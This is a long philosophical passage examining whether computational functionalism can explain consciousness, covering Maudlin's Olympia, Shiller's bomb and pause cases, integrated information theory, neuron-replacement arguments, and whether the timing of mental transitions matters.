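A computational theory of consciousness needs both the sufficiency and necessity claims. Maudlin supports supervenience by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam had a toothache at 12:05, the toothache should depend on what was happening in Sam's brain at 12:05, and an object that didn't interact with Sam could not have made a difference. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports Colin Klein's supporting point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

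Many attacks on computational theories rely on how silly a mind made of beer cans and windmills sounds. Maudlin rejects these attacks because he finds it just as mysterious that neurons can produce a toothache. He asks instead how little a machine could physically do and still count as running the program. He requires each change of state to be a real physical change, which rules out arguments like Putnam's that even a rock can count as running a program.

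He starts with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program in an ordinary way. Klara is made of clockwork and might be as large as the solar system. It stores data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. It reads a trough by lowering a float into it and changes the entry by filling or draining the trough. We can move the troughs without affecting the computation if we give Klara a map. So we put them in the order Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara visits one trough twice, we put a trough in both places and join the two with a pipe.

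Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, from three kinds of part:

- **An arm** travels along the row from left to right. It fills the troughs that Klara would have filled and knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied. It makes the right changes in the right order without reading anything.
- **A float** sits in each trough, held by a latch at the level the water should have on this run. The latch opens as the arm passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
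- **A copy of Klara** stands at each trough, jammed by a block of wood in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. A chain connects the block to the float. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm.

A run of a million steps would need a million and two copies. With all of them in place, Olympia meets the counterfactual condition, because it does what Klara would have done whatever the troughs contain.

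When Olympia runs with the expected data, the arm goes along the row, the floats stay still, and none of the copies moves. According to the sufficiency claim, Olympia has a toothache. On a second run, without the copies, the arm would do the same thing whatever was in the troughs, so it isn't performing any nontrivial computation, and according to the necessity claim there is no toothache. But the physical activity was the same on both runs, so by supervenience there should have been a toothache on both or on neither.

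We could even leave the copies in place and hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each one, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if they started to turn. Or the chains could rust until they would snap if anything pulled them. Either change would end the toothache, although everything that moved would still move exactly as before.

### Which claim should a functionalist give up?

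One response is that the activity wasn't the same, because the machine would have behaved differently if the data had been different. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons. Removing them changes only what the ball would have done after a harder push.

Another response is to give up supervenience. Maudlin thinks this would undermine brain science. In his example, two recordings of someone's brain match neuron for neuron, but between them a synapse that played no part in either episode was cut. Any neuroscientist would infer that the person had the same experience twice. According to Maudlin, the computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time. This example is weaker than Olympia, because cutting one spare synapse changes the brain's program only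 slightly, and Maudlin accepts that infinitely many programs would make a system capable of consciousness. The problem becomes serious only if we cut so many spare connections that the brain can do nothing except what it actually does.

Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. She argues that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible once we separate the two.

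Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, keeps supervenience and changes the account of computation. On his account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that computes. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped, because fragility depends on the glass itself. Similarly, a machine can be running a program even if it would fail on some inputs. It doesn't need a million spare copies of Klara to run the program, so jamming them doesn't stop it from running.

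But how many inputs must the machine be able to handle? If one is enough, the arm alone is running the toothache program, and it is hard to see why a replay isn't running it too. If more than one is needed, the parts that would handle the others might be idle on this run, and Maudlin could jam them. Klein's best answer is probably that in any normal machine the same parts handle all the inputs, so no one could disable the unused responses without altering a part that is in use.

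Kanai and Ma require that the parts that would have responded differently also help to produce the present state. In their two-variable system, the memory that holds y is read and rewritten at every step, so the part that would have behaved differently if y had been different is a working part. In Olympia, the corresponding parts are the motionless copies of Klara. Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but it is the only part that is active. By their standard, Klara might have a toothache and Olympia does not. The standard is harder to apply to a brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a zero in a list of numbers carries information, and so does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. A silent neuron may therefore be doing something, and Kanai and Ma would need to explain how it differs from an idle one.

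Maudlin would probably welcome this kind of answer. He thinks Olympia refutes only the view that running a program is enough. Other functionalists care about the causal process that produces behaviour, so they can ignore the copies of Klara, which play no part in it. His argument doesn't count against a brain made of silicon or water pipes in which each part acts on the next.

The argument is also weaker against the order-only view of cognition than against the same view of consciousness. Maudlin tries to extend it to cognition by imagining an Olympia that solves a problem intelligently when the pieces of metal are out of the way and stupidly when they are moved over a few centimetres, although it does the same thing both times. This is less absurd than it sounds, because when a pupil gets a sum right, we decide whether they understood it by asking what they would have done with different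 numbers. Whether a tooth hurts doesn't seem to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances.

### The bomb that never goes off

Derek Shiller's article "Bomb Threats for Functionalists", quoted in the commentary *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, raises a similar problem with an ordinary human brain. Someone is standing next to a bomb that has a high chance of exploding at every millisecond. If it exploded, it would instantly vaporise their whole brain. By sheer luck, it never does, and surely the person is conscious the whole time.

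Suppose the chance of an explosion is one half in each millisecond. Then the chance that the brain lasts for ten milliseconds is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it lasts for a tenth of a second is about 1 in 10³⁰. Whatever state the brain is in, the state most likely to follow within a few milliseconds is vapour. The brain makes all its normal transitions, but it no longer makes them reliably, and reliability is what the counterfactual condition requires. Functionalists therefore need a reason to disregard the bomb. Shiller considers several:

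| Proposal | Shiller's objection |
|---|---|
| Ignore all external forces. | Brains need some external forces, such as pressure, in order to work. |
| Ignore abnormal external forces. | What counts as normal depends on other people or on evolutionary history, so an exact duplicate of you might be conscious or not because of distant events. |
| Ignore destructive external forces. | A device that was very likely to disrupt your vision with magnetic pulses, but never did, would raise the same problem without destroying anything. |
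| Hold the actual forces fixed. | Systems that work by responding to changing forces would then generally not be conscious. |
| Say that the brain keeps its dispositions and the bomb only stops them from showing. | There may be no general fact about whether something removes a disposition or merely stops it from showing. |

The last proposal is that only dispositions that depend on the inside of the system matter. This resembles what Klein says about computation, and the commentary treats it with some sympathy. Shiller responds by imagining a tiny bomb at each synapse in the brain. The commentary grants that this is a problem but says we should trust our intuitions less here. We know from sport, driving and combat that people stay conscious when things around them could easily have disrupted their brains, but we have no experience of anything like explosive synapses.

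The commentary's solution is to drop unused dispositions. On this view, experience depends on which states actually cause which others. The bystander's neurons cause one another to fire exactly as they would if the bomb weren't there, so the bystander is conscious. Shiller objects, citing Chalmers, that functionalists need counterfactuals to avoid absurd results such as Putnam's rock. But the commentary notes that a wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word already differ a great deal in what actually causes what. That is plausible, but it leaves open which of these differences matter for consciousness. The solution also means giving up computational functionalism, because a program includes instructions for inputs that never arrive.

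The commentary offers interpretationism as an alternative. On this view, people have whatever experiences are attributed to them by the interpretation that best combines simplicity with making them rational. The bystander behaves just like anyone else, so the best interpretation makes them conscious. But it is hard to explain on this view why someone sees one particular shade of blue when seeing a slightly different shade would have been just as rational.

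### Three ways to count to eight

Two systems can also have the same complete transition diagram, including transitions they never make, but different internal wiring. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the wiring can determine whether there is a single conscious system or several much simpler ones.

The theory is about how much a system's parts affect one another. To measure this, we take a system in its present state and ask how strongly that state determines what the system was doing just before and will do next. Then we cut some of the connections and ask again. The more difference the cut makes, the more the system works as a whole. For the effect of one part on another, the calculation in Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, comes down to this:

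φ = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the effect given the part's present state, and q is the probability of the same effect after the cut. Suppose unit B always copies unit A, and A is on. Then p is 1. If we cut the connection, B is as likely to be off as on, so q is ½ and φ is 1. If B copies A only nine times out of ten, φ falls to about 0.76.

For a whole system, we look for the cut that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it could affect. The difference this cut makes is called φₛ. If some cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero, and the system is not a single conscious thing. If φₛ is above zero and no overlapping system has a higher value, we repeat the calculation for all the combinations of units within the system, and for the ways their causes and effects overlap. The sum of the results is Φ, which according to IIT is the quantity of consciousness.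 Φ is measured in ibits. Chandaria and colleagues warn against confusing these with ordinary bits of information, which measure how much an outside observer learns.

Albantakis and colleagues apply this to three devices that could work a tollbooth. Each has three units, A, B and C, which can be on (1) or off (0), so it has eight possible states. Each coin moves the device on to its next state, and the eighth coin opens the gate and resets the count. As a machine table, the three devices are identical. They differ in which combination of units stands for which number. To see why this matters, compare two simple ways of building such a counter:

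| Coins so far | Binary counter (A B C) | Ring counter (A B C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 |

In the binary counter, A changes with every coin, B changes if A was on, and C changes if A and B were both on. A affects B and C, but neither affects A. In the ring counter, B takes A's previous value, C takes B's previous value, and A's next value depends on all three, so every unit eventually affects every other.

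The three devices that Albantakis and colleagues analyse also begin 000, 100, 010. After one coin, their values are:

| Device | φₛ | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | Splits into three separate systems, each with a low Φ |

In the third device, as in the binary counter, influence runs only forward from A. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* explains that a cut can be one-way, removing only what a part receives or only what it sends. Cutting the inputs to A from B and C changes nothing, because there are none. Chandaria and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two computers with the same behaviour have Φ values of 391.25 and less than 6.

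A functionalist can accept that the three tollbooth devices differ, because they have the same organisation only if we describe them as Putnam's simple automata. As combinatorial-state automata, the binary counter and the ring counter are different machines, since flipping C by hand changes A's next value in the ring counter but not in the binary one. Chandaria and colleagues also point out that, according to IIT, two systems with exactly the same cause–effect structure have the same experience even if they are made of different materials. IIT therefore allows multiple realizability, as functionalists do, but many functionalists disagree with it about which causal facts matter.

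The disagreement is greater over a computer that simulates a brain in detail. Kanai and Ma cite an argument by Findlay and colleagues (2024), based on integrated information theory (IIT), that a conventional computer could reproduce another system's functions perfectly without having its experience. They object that the argument treats the computer's hardware components as the units. Combinations of components might better capture a system's own organisation, and IIT does not have to rule those out.

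Kanai and Ma also question IIT's exclusion postulate, which says that a system is conscious at only one grain. We can describe a brain neuron by neuron or region by region, and millisecond by millisecond or second by second. Each description may give a different φ, and IIT counts only the grain with the highest. Because the postulate covers time as well as space, *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) describes consciousness as flowing "with a specific velocity". Kanai and Ma see no need to assume that only one grain counts. If several can, a simulation might be conscious at the level of the simulated brain, whatever the hardware is doing. They claim only that the argument against simulated minds depends on the postulate, not that they have refuted it.

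IIT's privileged grain of time doesn't appear to require a mind to run at a certain speed, though relative timing seems to matter. The formula for φ contains probabilities but no units of time. If every process in a brain became a thousand times slower, the grain with the highest φ would become a thousand times longer, and its φ would stay the same. If only half the neurons slowed down, the probabilities over any given interval would change, and φ would probably change too.

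A purely feed-forward system can produce any pattern of inputs and outputs that a system with feedback can, but IIT gives the feed-forward system a φₛ of zero. Since the two would behave identically, no experiment that relied on their behavior could show that only one of them was conscious. Critics have turned this into a general argument against theories that allow such substitutions. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) proves that a certain class of functionalist theories does not allow them.

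Anyone who rejects functionalism because of Olympia cannot appeal to IIT for support, since IIT implies that Maudlin's supervenience claim is false. In one example, Albantakis and colleagues consider a network of five units with a Φ of 22.26. Φ falls somewhat when one unit, E, switches off, but it drops to 3.35 when E is off and cannot switch on. E is inactive in both cases, so according to IIT, what an inactive part could have done affects experience.

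### Would it help to add timing?

Requiring the right timing would not solve any of these problems. The replay's neurons fire at the same moments as the brain's. We could drive Olympia's arm at Klara's pace. The bystander's brain runs at its normal speed, and the tollbooth devices all change state when given the same coins.

The order-only view still faces some difficulty as an account of consciousness, because it includes the counterfactual condition, and Olympia and the bomb both make that condition look irrelevant to what someone is feeling. A functionalist who added durations but kept the condition would face the same difficulty, as would defenders of IIT. The tollbooth devices count only against versions of functionalism that ignore a system's parts. These cases are least threatening to functionalists who care only about what actually causes what, and those functionalists can still disagree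 about whether it matters how long the causing takes.

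## Why would the timing of the transitions not matter?

Computational functionalists can point out that the theory of computation they started from makes no use of durations. A Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, gives the table for a machine that adds. Each number is a row of 1s, with a 0 between the two numbers, so 1 + 1 appears on the tape as 101. The head moves right, writes a 1 over the 0, continues to the end of the row, erases the last 1 and goes back, leaving 11. The machine goes through eight steps, in states 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, before it halts.

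State 3 comes after state 2, but it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in either. Weiskopf (2004) writes that "Turing Machine time is just order" in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, which defends symbolic models of thought against critics who want them to include real time. A clerk with a pencil might take a week over the eight steps and a circuit less than a millionth of a second, but both would have run the same machine.

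So a computation has no duration of its own. Durations could still matter to minds, because a computational description might leave out something that a mind needs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason to think that it leaves out nothing of that kind.

### Do thoughts have durations?

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, distinguishes between types and tokens of mental events. Thinking that 2 + 3 = 5 is a type, and one person's thinking it at noon on Tuesday is a token of that type. On Pylyshyn's view, the token is also an event in that person's brain, with a temperature, a volume and a duration. But if physically different events can all be the same thought, there is no reason to expect all its possible tokens to have the same temperature or volume. Pylyshyn thinks the same is true of duration, so the type has no particular duration even though each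 token does.

He allows that every occurrence of some elementary mental operation might turn out to take roughly the same amount of time. That would be an important discovery about the brain, but the duration would still be only a physical correlate of the operation, not part of what the operation is.

The argument assumes that duration, like temperature, is not part of a state's causal role. One could plausibly deny this for some states. A short-term memory that outlasted all of a person's other memories would hardly be a short-term memory. But this example compares processes within the same system, so it supports a requirement on their relative timing, not on how many seconds they take.

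### What reaction times are evidence for

Psychologists have timed mental processes since the 1860s, when Franciscus Donders introduced the subtractive method. According to *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, the psychologist times two tasks, one of which needs an extra stage of processing, and subtracts the shorter time from the longer to find how long the extra stage takes.

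Pylyshyn treats reaction times as indirect evidence of how many basic steps a process takes, not as measurements of how long a type of mental event lasts. He also denies that they are just more responses for a model to predict, since a program could fit the data perfectly by printing the right answer with the right time beside it, without working the way a person does.

A computer that can go straight to an item by its name can use a method called hash coding to look things up in a table in about the same number of steps however many items there are. A Turing machine imitating this method has to move along its tape, and its number of steps grows with the square of the number of items, so doubling the table quadruples the work. If more steps take more time, we can tell the two machines apart by how their lookup times change as the table grows. We can't tell them apart by the total time for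 a single lookup, because that depends on how fast the hardware is.

Pylyshyn calls two programs complexity-equivalent if the number of steps they take varies with the input in the same way. He says any model that is supposed to work as the mind does must be complexity-equivalent to it and also produce the right outputs. So he considers how reaction times vary with the input but disregards the overall speed.

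The method relies on the assumption that more steps take more time, which can be false. A computer may take longer to read a disk only because a mechanical arm has farther to travel. People who imagine scanning a picture may take longer over longer distances because they are acting out how long they think real scanning would take. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot decide between computational models unless types of computational state correspond to types of brain state. Pylyshyn could accept this for human beings, because the correspondence has to hold among the people in the experiment but needn't extend to Martians.

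### Slowing everything by the same factor

A brain changes continuously, so we also need to know what happens to a continuous system when it slows down. Let x be the complete state of the system, and let f be the rule that gives its rate of change in each state:

dx/dt = f(x)

Now make every process k times slower, and call the state of the slowed system y:

dy/dt = f(y)/k

If both systems start in the same state, then y(t) = x(t/k). We can check this by differentiating:

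dy/dt = (1/k) × x′(t/k) = (1/k) × f(x(t/k)) = f(y)/k

If the original system reaches a state after t seconds, the slowed system reaches it after kt seconds. It passes through the same states in the same order. Slowing the system multiplies every interval by k, so a process that took three times as long as another still does.

For example, suppose a memory trace starts at strength 1 and fades according to dm/dt = −m/10, with time in seconds. A search for the memory takes five seconds, and the system recalls it if the trace is still above 0.5 when the search ends.

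| What we slow down | Search ends after | Strength of trace | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 seconds | 0.61 | Yes |
| Both processes, by a factor of 1,000 | 5,000 seconds | 0.61 | Yes |
| Only the search, by a factor of 2 | 10 seconds | 0.37 | No |
| Nothing, but both processes stop for an hour after 3 seconds | 3,605 seconds | 0.61 | Yes |

The second row is uniform rescaling. Nothing inside the system could detect the change, because any internal clock would also run 1,000 times slower. Anyone who thinks the slowed system has a different mind must therefore hold that the number of seconds matters in itself. That could be true, perhaps because experience needs electrical activity at a certain frequency. But functionalists have no reason to expect it, since the slowed system has the same functional organisation.

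The derivation doesn't cover irregular delays, because it assumes that k is constant and the same for every process. In the third row, the delay affects only one process, and the system ends up in a different state. This is consistent with the order-only view, because the system has made different transitions. In the fourth row, the states and their order stay the same, so the hour's gap matters only if relative timing does. Defenders and critics of the order-only view can both accept the derivation.

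It also assumes that nothing outside affects the system, or that the outside slows down too, so it doesn't cover a mind that slows down while its surroundings don't.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same when described in enough detail. This description, like his account of implementation, includes no durations.

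Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a robot with the same organisation as him, but with silicon chips in place of neurons, would have no experience. Chalmers starts out at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. We could turn him into the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. By the last replacement he has no experience, so it must have either faded gradually or disappeared suddenly along the way.

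Chalmers's experience might have vanished all at once, when a single chip went in. He thinks this very unlikely, because it would require a sudden jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. If it faded instead, then someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees only pale pink where Chalmers saw bright red uniforms. Joe's headache is the mildest twinge. Yet he describes the uniforms as bright red and complains about his head, because his organisation hasn't changed. He is rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would not fade.

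His second argument is about experiences that change instead of fading. Suppose the robot would see blue where Chalmers sees red. If we compare the brain at every tenth of the way through the replacement, at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in the colour he experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue. We install the silicon circuit that makes the difference beside the matching neurons in Chalmers's head, with a switch between the two. Each time we flip the switch, the apple on his desk should change colour for him. But both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way, so he can't notice or mention any change, even when he is paying full attention. These changing experiences are the "dancing qualia" of the title, qualia being the felt qualities of experience.

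John Searle had suggested that as the chips went in, the patient would realise they were going blind and try to cry out, but would hear their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this new belief, since every part of their brain is doing what it did before. Schwitzgebel (2024) raises a harder objection, which he calls the "audience problem", in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers is addressing people who doubt that silicon can be conscious, and they have no reason to trust a partly silicon person's reports about their experience.

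Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is conditional. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have questioned whether a chip could match a neuron closely enough.

### Would slower chips do?

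Chalmers's chips have to work among living neurons, so they must respond when the neurons they replace would have responded. Every brain in the series therefore has the same timing as the first. If the argument works, it shows that replacing the material makes no difference when the organisation and timing stay the same. Someone who thinks that a mind needs timing exact to the millisecond can accept the whole argument.

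Suppose instead that each chip takes a second to do what a neuron does in a few milliseconds. As soon as we installed one, its neighbours would change state before it had responded, and the brain would start making different transitions. It would no longer have the same organisation, so the argument would not apply. We could force the other neurons to wait, but only by adding a mechanism that the original brain lacked.

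Chalmers suggests slowing every neuron in the brain to the speed of the chips, then replacing the neurons with chips one at a time. This would show that the slow brain and the slow robot have the same experiences, but not that the slow brain has the same experiences as the brain at its original speed. Chalmers accepts that the dancing qualia argument leaves this open, though he thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could change the character of experience when nothing else could.

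We could try to fill the gap with another series, in which each brain runs one per cent slower than the one before, in surroundings that slow down to match. After about 1,390 steps, the brain would be a million times slower than the first. All the brains would make the same judgements about what they were experiencing. If the last one felt nothing, either experience would have vanished suddenly or some brain along the way would be as mistaken as Joe. A similar series could gradually lengthen a pause in which everything stopped together, which would challenge the view that experience depends on relative timing. Both series have the weakness that Schwitzgebel identifies, because they require us to trust the judgements of a system whose consciousness is in question.

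### Does computing the same thing make two minds alike?

Eliasmith thinks that many functionalists rely on a much quicker argument for multiple realizability. In condensed form, it runs:

1. Systems with minds are computational systems.
2. A Turing machine can completely describe any computational system.
3. We can define a Turing machine without mentioning what it is made of.
4. So we can define systems with minds without mentioning what they are made of.

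Eliasmith objects that "computational system" means a physical thing that computes, such as a brain, in the first premise, but has to mean a set of computations in the second, because that is all a Turing machine describes. Functionalists could repair the argument by adding that only a system's computations matter to cognition. Eliasmith replies that this leaves out time and resources.

He imagines two machines that compute whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. One takes less than a second, and the other takes nearly ten minutes because its design doesn't suit the task. They compute the same function, but if the object is a foe, the second machine may be destroyed before it finishes. Similarly, a machine that goes through all the right states for catching a baseball will miss the ball if it goes through them too slowly.

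Eliasmith also cites a result of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. To run one computer's program on another, we generally need an emulator, a program that imitates the first computer, and the emulator adds work. We can ignore this extra work only for infinitely long strings of symbols, which no brain has to deal with.

This combines a point about the number of steps with one about how long each step takes. Ritchie and Klein note in *Computing in the nick of time* that the complexity of an algorithm concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not clock time. Eliasmith's adding machine takes eight steps for 1 + 1 whether we build it from silicon or water pipes. If his slow recogniser takes more steps, and the excess grows with the input, Pylyshyn can already say that the two machines work differently. If it takes the same steps 600 times more slowly, the only problem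 is that it is too slow for a foe that still moves at normal speed.

The objection is strongest against functionalists who count two systems as mentally alike because they compute the same function. It also shows that the quick argument needs another premise. But neither Putnam's argument about octopuses nor the one from gradual replacement depends on Turing machines. Lewis and the psychofunctionalists can include durations in a mental state's causal role. Teleological functionalists define mental states by their purpose, and Eliasmith treats his objection as only a warning to those of them who don't rely on any notion of equivalence.

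Chalmers is in a more awkward position, because on his definition the same steps at a different speed make the same organisation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he accepts that some properties depend on more than organisation. For example, an aeroplane on the ground can have the same organisation as one that is flying. He also makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge. He could say that the slow recogniser decides just as the fast one does, but too late. That is plausible for a deliberate judgement, but less so for catching a ball, where being on time is most of the skill. In a reply to Chalmers, Miłkowski (2011) argues that timing is crucial in cognitive research.

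In a note, Eliasmith suggests attaching times to a function's inputs and outputs, so that a machine that gives the right answer at the wrong time computes a different function. His two recognisers would then no longer be equivalent. But a silicon machine and a water machine could still compute the same function if they were equally fast, so a functionalist who accepted the suggestion could keep multiple realizability and give up only the claim that timing doesn't matter.

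## What becomes of a mind that is slowed, paused or scattered in time?

A functionalist who says timing doesn't matter has to accept some strange minds. One could consist of people with radios and take ten minutes to answer a simple question. Another could be paused for a thousand years in the middle of a thought.

### A nation that thinks slowly

Block imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head instead of a brain. A card on the wall shows the current state of the machine table that describes you, and a bank of lights shows what the sense organs are receiving. Each man handles one entry in the table. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then gives these jobs to the population of China, who control an artificial body by radio. On the order-only view, the nation has the same mind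 as you as long as everyone follows the table, but Block doubts that it would feel anything.

The nation would also be slow. If each step took a second, compared with about five milliseconds in a brain, everything would take 200 times as long. A question that you could answer in three seconds would take the nation ten minutes to answer.

Block considers the objection that a system this slow has no mind, since we could not hold a conversation or play cards with it. He replies with a story about creatures who seem almost lifeless until we watch time-lapse films of them and see them chatting to one another. They can make sense of us only by slowing down their films of us. It would be parochial to deny that they think just because they are slower than we are.

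Block's objection therefore does not depend on the nation's slowness, and imagining everyone working as fast as neurons makes it no easier to believe that the nation feels pain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises the possibility that the example shows only that a mind's processes must have the right spacing and timing. The case for a spacing requirement is slightly stronger than the case for a timing requirement. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, considers a rule that the material making up any one part of a mind must be connected. The nation breaks this rule, but Shiller warns that a human brain may break it too.

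### Dennett on speed

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, gives speed a much larger role. He was replying to Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions sensibly by following written rules for handling Chinese characters. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett objects that a person working through the rules by hand would be hopelessly slow, and that speed is essential to intelligence. He argues that a creature that can't work out what matters in its changing surroundings quickly enough to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complicated it is.

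Defenders of the order-only view can agree about practical intelligence. Like Eliasmith's slow recogniser, the creature is just too slow for its surroundings, and it might manage well among Block's time-lapse creatures. Dennett's point is also about an ability, so even if he is right, the slow creature might still have experiences.

### A pause of a thousand years

In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) discusses computers that interweave many computations, so that each one keeps stopping and starting. In a draft quoted in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, he asks what would happen if we paused a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Would the experience last all that time, or would the subject feel nothing?

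A pause leaves the causal links intact. The computer's memory holds the last state, and when we restart the machine, that state leads to the next one as it would have without the pause. On the order-only view, the subject therefore carries on without noticing a gap. If we stopped the machine halfway through an "ouch" and restarted it a millennium later, it would simply finish the word. This is odd, but people also wake from an anaesthetic with no sense that hours have passed.

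It is harder to say what happens during the pause. Block's drinks machine stays in S2, with five cents in credit, for as long as the customer hesitates. If pain is a state of that kind, a machine paused in it for a thousand years is in pain the whole time. Many people would find it absurd to say this of a machine that can't think about the pain, try to escape it or later remember how long it lasted.

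The best reply is that pain is a process that takes many transitions, in which damage leads to distress, distress spoils concentration, and so on, so a system can't be in pain at a single instant. On this view, a paused machine's pain stops until the machine is restarted, just as a song stops when we pause the record.

Shiller's other example makes this reply harder to defend. He imagines a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years, so that it "sits motionless for centuries" between steps. If each step covers five milliseconds of brain activity, one second of thought takes 200,000 years. Shiller asks whether its experiences would be periodic. If nobody feels anything during a pause, this subject might seem to feel something only once a millennium, for an instant. But an ordinary digital computer also waits between ticks, though for less than a millionth of a second, and the order-only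 view does not distinguish long waits from short ones.

A functionalist could answer that an experience belongs to a whole run of steps, and that there is no further fact about what the subject feels at a given instant between them. Similarly, two people can be playing chess by post even though at most moments neither is making a move. On this view, the slow computer has one long experience spread over many ticks. The thousand-year pause also falls within an experience, but doesn't make it fuller or longer for the subject. The drawback is that we can no longer ask exactly when, by the clock, someone is in pain.

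Human experience may raise the same problem. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2023) describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of vertical lines, some slightly offset to one side. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 290 to 450 milliseconds of each other. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were much closer together. This suggests that the brain collects visual information over a window of about 450 milliseconds and then starts afresh, so what we see changes in jumps.

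What we experience could change in jumps without experience ever stopping. Mogensen compares two kinds of screen. A cathode ray tube flickers on and off, whereas a liquid crystal display holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If consciousness is like the tube, we are unconscious for part of every second without noticing, but if it is like the liquid crystal display, experience continues between changes, and perhaps it would in the slow computer too. Mogensen thinks Herzog's results don't support the existence of gaps. The comparison with the slow computer is also imperfect, because neurons stay active during a visual window, whereas nothing in the computer changes between ticks.

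### Brains on paper

Some slow minds seem impossible for reasons that have little to do with pace. In another of Shiller's examples, a company publishes a yearly atlas showing the state of each neuron in a single brain. To prepare the next edition, the editors go through last year's copy page by page and work out what each neuron would do next, taking account of inputs to the brain and recording its outputs. At one step a year, a second of thought would take about 200 years.

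The atlas has everything the order-only view requires. Each edition leads to the next, and if last year's had shown a silent neuron as firing, this year's would be different too. The view therefore implies that a person is thinking somewhere in the library. That would be just as hard to accept if the editors produced 200 editions a second.

Shiller traces the trouble to what he calls integrity. He imagines a machine that takes in a frozen human brain, dismantles it and builds a new frozen brain from different atoms, in the state the old one would have reached next. The new brain then goes back into the machine. Shiller's intuition is that the series of brains would not be conscious, though he claims only that this is plausible even if functionalism is true. None of the material lasts from one step to the next, and the brains do nothing themselves, because the machine produces each new state.

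A functionalist could require a mind to have lasting parts that act on one another, but let them do so at any speed. That would exclude the atlas and the frozen brains but allow a slow biological brain. It might also exclude many ordinary computers, because they move data around in memory and rely on a processor to change it.

### Neurons a light-day apart

In Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981), a man's body is rotting away, so his friends keep his brain alive in a bath of nutrients and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. When an accident splits the brain, they link the halves by wire, and later by radio. Then they replace the link with impulse cartridges and keep dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath and cartridge. People start to wonder whether the neurons need to fire at the right times.

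If distance, connection and timing are all irrelevant to experience, neurons firing in different people's heads, in different centuries, could together make up any experience, even if nobody arranged it. This is a good reason to reject the idea that an experience is just a collection of neural firings.

Zuboff's story isn't a reason to reject the order-only view. People who hold that view can agree with his scientists through the wire and radio stages, because the neurons still affect one another. They disagree once the cartridges are introduced, because from then on no neuron makes another fire, and the brain is only a replay.

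Suppose neuron C fires only if signals from neurons A and B reach it within a few milliseconds of each other. If we move A a light-hour away and B a light-day away, A's signal arrives 23 hours before B's, and C stays silent. The brain now makes different transitions, so on the order-only view it may no longer have the same mind. We could repair it by giving C a device that holds A's signal until B's arrives. If we did this throughout the brain, all the old transitions would return, but they would take days instead of milliseconds. The order-only view implies that the man would then have his pleasant experiences again, spread over a region larger than the orbits of the solar system's planets. This is about as strange as the nation of China thought experiment.

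### Counting to ten in the wrong order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments on a simulated copy of himself. The copy counts aloud and notices nothing unusual, even when the computer works out its states in the wrong order and in widely separated places. Durham comes to believe that a mind needs no machine to connect its states and could exist in events scattered through the universe.

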